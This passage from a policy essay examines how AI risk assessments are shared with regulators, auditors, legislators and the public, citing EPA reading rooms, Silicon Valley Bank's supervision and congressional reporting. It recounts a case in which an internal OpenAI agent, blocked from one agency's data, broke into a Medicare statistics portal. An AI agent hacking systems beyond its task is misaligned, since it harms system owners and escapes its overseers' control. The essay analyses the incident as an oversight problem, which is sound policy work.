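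EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing, describes the system that resulted. The government opened 55 reading rooms across the country, where visitors who show photo identification may read paper copies of the analyses for up to ten plants a month. They can't photocopy them or take them away. At that rate, one person would need about a century to read the analyses for all of the roughly 12,000 plants covered, but a resident can read about a nearby plant in an afternoon.

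Few people visit the reading rooms that hold the plants' accident plans. EPA's headquarters reading room, where most visits take place, had 36 visitors from 2022 through 2024. When the agency contacted several state and local offices for an earlier review, none had recorded a visit. EPA expects visits to become largely unnecessary because a public website, Right to Know, covers the plans. Nobody knows whether the access restrictions ever stopped an attack.

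EPA also runs an online tool that tells people whether an address lies in the danger zone of any plant. It expects the tool to get about 322 inquiries a year, compared with 17 visits to all the reading rooms combined. Both numbers are tiny for a country of more than 300 million people, but residents can use the tool to find out what most of them would ask, without learning which plant would make the deadliest target.

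An AI reading room would mainly serve independent experts, since few members of the public would travel to read a long technical assessment. A dozen biologists and security researchers could make the room worthwhile if they were free to publish their conclusions. They would need more access than a chemical plant's neighbour gets, including the right to take notes and ask the developer questions. Someone could check their notes for dangerous details before they left, but that person shouldn't work for the developer.

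### Which parts can go to which recipient

The breaches are a good reason to limit copies of the most dangerous pages, but not to hide the company's mistakes.

| Content | Regulator and auditor | Audit office and legislators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that help an attacker | A few specialists, reading on the developer's premises | The conclusion, with the audit office checking that specialists read the rest | A plain statement of how much the model could help |
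| Weaknesses in safeguards | The same specialists, until they have confirmed the repair | That a serious weakness exists, and the repair deadline | The same notice unless it would point to the gap, and an account after the repair |
| Trade secrets | Whatever they need to check a safety claim | The audit office can read them if its work requires it | Usually nothing |
| Embarrassing facts | Everything | Everything | Everything |

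An audit office could confirm that the regulator had read the restricted pages by sending a technical specialist to the company's premises, if the legislature gave the office that right.

With the public column, a developer could still hide some embarrassing facts by labeling them security risks, unless the regulator or the auditor has the final say on the labels. Each restriction should also have an end date. For a weakness in a safeguard, that could be 30 days after the auditor confirms the repair, with an extension only if another developer is still exposed.

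Some findings are harmless alone but dangerous together, which makes it hard to decide what to publish. Publishing that a model knows a great deal about biology is fairly safe while its filters work. If readers also learn that the filters are failing this week, they know which model to try and when. A regulator could publish the finding about biology immediately, withhold the news about the filters until they are repaired, and make the developer restrict the model in the meantime.

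## Whether anyone can act on what they receive

Letting only a few officials read the most dangerous pages of a risk assessment makes sense if they act on what they read. To do that, they have to understand the assessment, be free to tell someone else about it, and have the power to act before the harm occurs. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had expert staff, access to the bank's files and strong legal powers, but the bank failed while they were still preparing to use those powers.

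### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank took most of its deposits from technology companies and their investors, largely in amounts above the deposit insurance limit. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

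*Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. These were problems that Federal Reserve examiners had raised and the bank had not yet fixed. GAO found that supervisors had identified concerns as early as 2018, both at this bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days later.

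The Federal Reserve's regional branch lowered Silicon Valley Bank's rating in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action in August, according to the GAO findings quoted in regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Seven months later, the branch still hadn't finished the action, which would have required the bank to fix its problems.

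In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) gave four causes for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The first was bad management at the bank. The second and third were that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they had found. The fourth, which bankregblog quotes in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, was a change in supervisory policy that had reduced standards. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so he had some reason to blame his predecessor's policy.

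GAO gave a more mundane explanation, that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a finding to an enforcement action were often unclear, which may have caused delay. In November 2024 GAO added that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable rules on corporate governance and risk management, and that this may also have delayed stronger action. Both explanations could be true, since a cautious official can more easily wait when the procedures are unclear about when to act.

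The supervisors therefore understood only part of the danger, but enough to have acted sooner. Their findings were confidential, so hardly anyone outside could press them to act. The Federal Reserve released many of the documents with its review, according to Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, but by then the bank had been closed for seven weeks. GAO can read bank examination files, but its reports on the bank also came after the failure.

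One remedy is to decide in advance what will force a regulator to act. US law already requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. The rule didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital looked healthy until shortly before it failed. GAO had suggested in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on other warning signs. In March 2024 it asked Congress to consider requiring them and asked the Federal Reserve to set measurable criteria for escalation, according to regreport.info's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024).

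An AI law would have trouble copying the capital rule, because there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. It could use cruder triggers, such as a missed repair deadline or a safeguard that fails the same test twice. The regulator would then have to restrict the model within a fixed number of days or explain in writing why it had not. A developer could try to stay just short of a trigger, but officials would no longer need to agree that the situation was serious before the regulator had to respond.

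### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

The Australian government had the opposite problem in 2026, because it knew nothing about the breach until OpenAI told it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by another agency, Services Australia.

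| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves some non-public data | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old training and test runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | Still only OpenAI |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia |
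| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | Two agencies |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | Central government |
| By 24 September | The prime minister describes the breach in a speech at the United Nations | The public |

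OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. The company has said that it wanted to finish investigating first, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

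The government then took nine days to get the news from Services Australia's inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the security staff treated it as one. They sensibly checked that the weakness was real and began repairs. But the AI Safety Institute was better placed to ask why an agent researching medical spending had started hacking, and it was among the last to hear. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but Services Australia didn't contact the company for details until 22 September.

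The first reader's job thus affected how the government understood the report. A law can reduce this problem fairly easily by naming a recipient with staff on duty and stating whom the recipient must tell and how soon.

### The laws that didn't apply

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. The country's main breach-reporting laws put the duty to report on whoever runs the system or holds the data. Its privacy rules apply only to personal information, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed any.

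Foreign laws were little help. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident probably excluded the breach, since nobody was hurt. Any internal-use summary that mentioned the agent's missing safeguards would probably have stayed with Cal OES. The EU's reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches may not have applied either, because the portal was outside Europe and the agent was used internally.

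Criminal law also fit poorly, because computer crimes usually depend on a person's intent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wanted to stop companies from arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". OpenAI won't face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

### What publicity achieved

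The government and OpenAI responded quickly once the public knew. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released its *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of reporting duties, information-sharing and penalties. Four days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

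On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on developers that refuse independent checks or don't report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would test the models.

The recommendations are more cautious, asking the government to "consider" mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed law.

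The government also kept the review's findings secret, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said they showed that Australia already had "really good" cybersecurity protections, a claim the public had no way to check. But a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the correspondence, and on 23 November a minister tabled it in parliament. Most of the detailed timeline became public because of her request, five months after the breach.

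### Inspection and alarms

Payman could ask for the documents because the breach was already public. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for a legislature to watch over government agencies, police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency, then step in when somebody complains.

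Patrols take a lot of effort, much of it spent on agencies that are behaving well. Alarms take less effort from legislators because other people do most of the watching. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore argued that a Congress that rarely inspects agencies may still be overseeing them. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than earlier researchers had thought, so it may also patrol more than they assumed.

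Outsiders can raise an alarm only if they can see evidence of a problem, as the Midas Project could when it read OpenAI's published commitments. If a developer failed to send Cal OES a confidential summary, no outsider would know to complain. A few investors and journalists noticed the bond losses in Silicon Valley Bank's public accounts months before it failed, but they couldn't see that examiners had 31 unresolved findings.

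When developers file risk assessments confidentially, most outsiders can't see them and raise concerns, so oversight depends mainly on the agency's own inspection. Employees can still report their company, and an auditor may be allowed to warn a regulator, but a legislature that hears nothing can't tell whether the agency is reading the files carefully or not at all.

Alarms work poorly for catastrophic risks, because people usually complain after something has hurt them. Nobody should wait for victims to report that a model helped someone make a biological weapon. That is a good reason for specialists to inspect the confidential pages and to report near misses as well as disasters, but a weaker reason to hide a file's existence. A regulator could publish a log of each developer's filings, with the model's name, the filing date and the date an official finished reading each one. Outsiders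 could then at least complain about a report that was missing or had sat unread for six months.

### What happens to reports that Congress demands

Legislators who want to oversee an agency often begin by requiring it to send reports. In 2014 David Fahrenthold reported in the Washington Post that Congress was due to receive 4,291 reports that year from 466 agencies and nonprofit organisations. Congress has itself doubted that it needs so many, and in 1995 it passed a law that ended most of the regular reports then on its list unless legislators chose to keep them.

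Agencies don't always send Congress required reports on time. GAO found in 2015 that the State Department had sent only six reports since 2006 on trade in weapons technology with Iran, North Korea and Syria, although the law called for two a year. This also delayed the department's decisions on sanctions, which were tied to the reports. According to the researcher Christopher Soghoian, the Justice Department sent Congress five years of annual reports on telephone surveillance in a single batch in 2004. If legislators had relied on those reports, somebody should have noticed much earlier that they were missing.

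Recipients may also fail to read an assessment. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise war with Iraq, intelligence agencies gave it a secret 92-page assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Washington Post later reported, citing aides who guarded the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. Senator Bob Graham, who read the full text, voted against the war and later wrote that the assessment contained strong dissents.

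This was one document, and other members may have relied on briefings. But it was short by the standards of frontier AI, and the decision was among the most serious Congress makes. If senators mostly read summaries, whoever writes the summary of an AI risk assessment will greatly influence them.

Legislators get better results when they follow up. Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave, and agencies carry out most of GAO's recommendations, though often slowly. A law that requires an annual report, as SB 53 does for incidents, could also require a hearing on it within two months. A 2022 law requires federal agencies to send most mandated reports for publication on a single website, which makes a missing report easier to spot.

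### How each recipient scores

The scores below are judgements, and several rest on a single case. Cells are marked "No evidence" where the cases and studies discussed here provide none.

| Recipient | Understands the assessment | Free to speak about it | Can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No evidence on how well it reads Model Reports, though it has over 40 AI safety staff | Poor: confidentiality rules, and the Commission withheld X's report even while investigating X | Unproven: strong powers, but no remedy four months after OpenAI disclosed its July incident |
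| US Commerce Department | Disputed: Anthropic said officials misjudged the weakness in June | Free to speak but chose not to publish its reasons | Good: took two models offline within hours |
| Cal OES | No evidence that anyone assesses the summaries | Poor: no express power to share them | Poor: only the Attorney General can sue |
| Independent board or panel | No evidence, since neither Warner's board nor the EU panel routinely receives assessments | Mixed: the EU panel can send the AI Office an alert, but its members have signed confidentiality declarations | Poor: can only advise |
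| Auditor | Fairly good: METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports in detail, but few such auditors exist | Poor: Illinois lets the developer redact the audit | Poor alone: Gujarat's plants cut emissions because a regulator could close them |
| Public | Mixed: a news outlet spotted the gap in Anthropic's filters, but most people won't read 186 pages | Good: the Midas Project accused OpenAI openly | Poor: can't sue under SB 53, and investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its warnings |
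| Legislature | Poor without help: few senators read the Iraq assessment | Good for open material, poor for secrets, as Senator Wyden found | Slow: Australia held a hearing within weeks, but its AI bill is due in 2027 |
| Audit office | No evidence on AI assessments, though GAO has explained failures in bank supervision | Good: reports publicly to legislators | Slow: GAO raised new bank triggers in 2011 and was still asking in 2024 |

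The Commerce Department acted quickly, but before outsiders could examine the evidence. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent months building a case while the bank grew weaker. A law could allow a fast temporary restriction and then require officials to publish their reasons within a few weeks, so that a mistaken order wouldn't last.

Governments may also give one body the expertise to assess risks without giving any body the power to act on them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some of the most capable models, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists a "power to stop" and controls on internal deployment among the gaps in British law. The institute could therefore understand a danger and still have to ask the company to address it.

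Most of the missing evidence is about whether officials understand the assessments they receive, since outsiders rarely see how an official judged a confidential file. An audit office could test this without publishing secrets. It could ask specialists to write a realistic risk assessment with several serious errors, such as a test that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and give it to the agency's reviewers. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, the legislature would learn that the agency needed better staff, and would learn it before a real assessment depended on those reviewers.
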